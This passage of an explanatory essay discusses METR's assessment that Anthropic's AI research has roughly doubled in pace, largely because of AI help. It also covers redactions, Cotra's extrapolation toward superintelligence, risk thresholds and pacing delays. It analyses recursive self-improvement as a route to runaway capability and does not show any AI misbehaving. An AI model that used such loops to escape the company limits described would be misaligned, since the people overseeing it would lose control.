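Other reasonable choices in METR's analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. This may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its rivals do, in which case its own series is the better guide. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but only on well-specified tasks, and it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

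METR also guesses, without using a formula, that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thinks other factors probably played a part in late 2025. Anthropic redacted the rest of the reasoning, so outsiders can't retrace how METR concluded that AI caused most of the acceleration.

If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, then AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7. The same calculation gives 1.4 and 2.4 at the ends of METR's confidence interval. Splitting the gain this way is crude, since causes can multiply one another, but it shows that the pace can double without AI alone having doubled it.

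The finding is worth taking seriously partly because it went against expectations. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, with the aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its main conclusions freely and disclose that there were redactions. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of progress in algorithms, some intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Those figures would be needed to estimate the returns to research effort, r.

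Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, because a list of what speeds up research would help any competitor. But investors might well like the conclusion, and the company was about to sell shares to the public, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Readers have to trust METR more than usual, and METR admits that criticising redactions could cost it future access. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between making models more capable and making them safe.

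### Other explanations for the steeper line

The public data are also consistent with AI having done less. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, points out that OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Developers train these models, by rewarding correct answers, to work through a problem at length before replying. Coding agents were then too weak to explain the change. Anthropic's models showed no similar acceleration until late 2025. Each company has therefore doubled its pace once, and Anthropic may simply have benefited from the same training method a year later.

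This is a serious alternative, and it fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. It explains less well why the faster pace has continued. Gains from a new training method should fade as researchers use up the easy ones, unless something else sustains the pace. Anthropic removed the part containing METR's evidence that AI is now doing so.

A second possibility is that Anthropic made one big jump by building a larger kind of model, Claude Mythos. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* to test this. A jump at Mythos fits the scores well, but only if the line also gets steeper afterwards, to about 1.6 or 1.7 times its earlier slope. The unreleased models that METR included make it hard to argue for a jump without a steeper slope, though someone who looked only at released models could still do so.

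Hiring may have helped too. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned it as a major factor. Another researcher preferred a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted.

### The company's own threshold

Anthropic's written policy for handling dangerous capabilities includes "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" as a warning threshold. According to the summary of the July 2026 version in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic reaches this threshold when it sees or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI automating research is plausibly the cause.

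Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August 2026 risk report that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reports that the company had become less confident in that assessment because models were scoring too high on its most concrete tests for the tests to measure further gains. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public text with the private version that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators.

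A figure of 1.97 is only negligibly below 2. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. By early November Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

A measurement as uncertain as METR's cannot show whether Anthropic's speedup is above or below twofold. A threshold like this works better if a company must act once it can no longer rule out having crossed it. Anthropic's policy partly does this, since it also counts a doubling that the company only expects.

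### Cotra's extrapolation

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence. She argues in three steps that doubling the pace of research takes far more help from AI than it seems to, and that this help could soon compound.

The first separates gains due to better software from gains due to more chips. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's models used to gain 10 points a year, 4 from growing training compute and 6 from better software. If they now gain 20 while compute still adds 4, software must now add 16, or 2.7 times as much as before. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times.

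Next she accounts for the compute that experiments need. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, software progress rises only with the square root of labour, so making software improve 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

Lastly, faster progress uses up the easy ideas faster, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more help. Cotra thinks that after several months, the necessary speed-up is around tenfold. She compares it to a bubble in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day that passes outside. Having ten times as many employees would achieve less, for the same reasons that limit what millions of copies can do.

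If AI already gives so much help and each better model gives more, Cotra's "naive" extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Kwa's July figure of about 2.5 is far below 10. Some of the gap exists because Anthropic's models have improved since then and because Kwa counted only help with code. Much of the rest comes from Cotra's first and third steps. Without those steps, doubling the pace requires only a 3.5-fold gain in labour under Greenblatt's rule. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a 12-fold gain from internal models, but such reports have been badly wrong before.

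Cotra's chain also assumes that AI caused about the whole doubling. If AI raised the pace to only 1.7 times its earlier rate, and a late training method or new staff accounted for the rest, the same invented numbers give roughly 2.2 at the first step and about 5 at the second. That is still a very large effect, but the next gains could more easily fall short of what her extrapolation requires.

### Work that nobody can mark automatically

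Salvaggio objects that the index consists mostly of problems whose answers a computer can check. Developers train models directly on such problems, so we should expect scores to rise quickly. Higher scores don't show that the models are improving at other parts of research, such as choosing a question or recognising that an approach has failed. He adds that every self-improvement loop relies on some signal to replace human judgment, and that no good signal exists for much of research. Salvaggio also says that Anthropic commissioned the assessment. The company did invite METR, but METR accepts no payment for its work.

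METR concedes much of this in its caution about "well-specified tasks". It also found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers spoke of "signs of life". So the 2026 acceleration came from AI helping people rather than replacing them, which is the weaker reading of recursive self-improvement.

Later results suggest that the gap between checkable and uncheckable work may be closing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on tasks relevant to AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on 20 November. They found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, with the longest now at 27 hours, up from about an hour in March 2025. The 27-hour tasks have checkable answers, but the models are also getting better at tasks that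 are hard to score. On the coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. These results show that models are acquiring the skills an improvement loop would need, but they don't measure how much faster any company is moving.

OpenAI has reported similar changes, but without an outside assessment on the scale of METR's. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), its agents do three days' work for every day that its human researchers do. A day of an agent's work may be worth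 much less than a day of a researcher's, so this is not necessarily equivalent to having four times the research staff. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such figures because research has many possible bottlenecks, and people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

### Why a doubled pace might not last

In the models of software progress described earlier, the long-run growth rate depends on how fast research effort grows. A single rise in effort, however large, speeds up progress only for a while. If AI made every researcher ten times as productive this year and then stopped improving as a research assistant, progress would jump, then gradually slow towards its old pace as the company used up the easier ideas. For the loop to sustain itself, each improvement in the models must add enough research help to make the next one possible. The threshold of 15% per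 capability point was meant to represent this requirement.

One year at double speed fits either case. METR's estimate compares two straight lines, one before October 2025 and a steeper one after it, which isn't enough to show whether the pace will rise again. dprkay suspects that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and has reached 2 only recently. If so, the speed-up is itself growing, as we would expect from the loop, but the scores are too few and too noisy to tell.

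Anthropic has also kept adding chips and people. Kwa estimates that compute triples each year, which by Greenblatt's rule would make research 1.6 times as productive every year even without help from AI. Nobody has yet observed a company like those in the models where research accelerates with a fixed stock of chips.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), however, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If experiment compute were about to severely limit research, the people METR interviewed would probably have noticed signs of it. Anthropic also redacted the details behind this finding. The most useful new evidence would be the same measurement repeated in a year, preferably with harder tests and published figures for the growth in chips and staff.

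### Six weeks and fourteen days

In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. No incident prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. Amodei had called in September for AI companies to improve their models more slowly.

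Both measures lengthen the generation time of the improvement loop. Anthropic chose them and could drop them, unlike the delays in Ord's examples, such as building a factory or finishing a training run.

The six-week delay will probably have little effect by itself. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled it in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The company continues smaller-scale research during the delay and can use what it learns in the January training run, while competitors don't have to wait.

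The 14-day rule has little effect now but would matter more if the loop sped up. If a new model takes four months, the rule makes the cycle about 12% longer. If automated research cut that time to four weeks, the rule would make the cycle 50% longer. Because each cycle would take at least two weeks, a company that kept to the rule could use at most 26 successive frontier models a year in its research, however clever they became. If every company did the same and no other loop were faster, a mathematical singularity would be impossible by Ord's theorem.

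A fourteen-day minimum would still allow 26 rounds a year. In Solomonoff's series, each round doubles the researchers' speed, so 26 rounds would multiply it by about 67 million. The rule also covers only new frontier models, so engineers could improve the program around an existing model and use the new version the same day.
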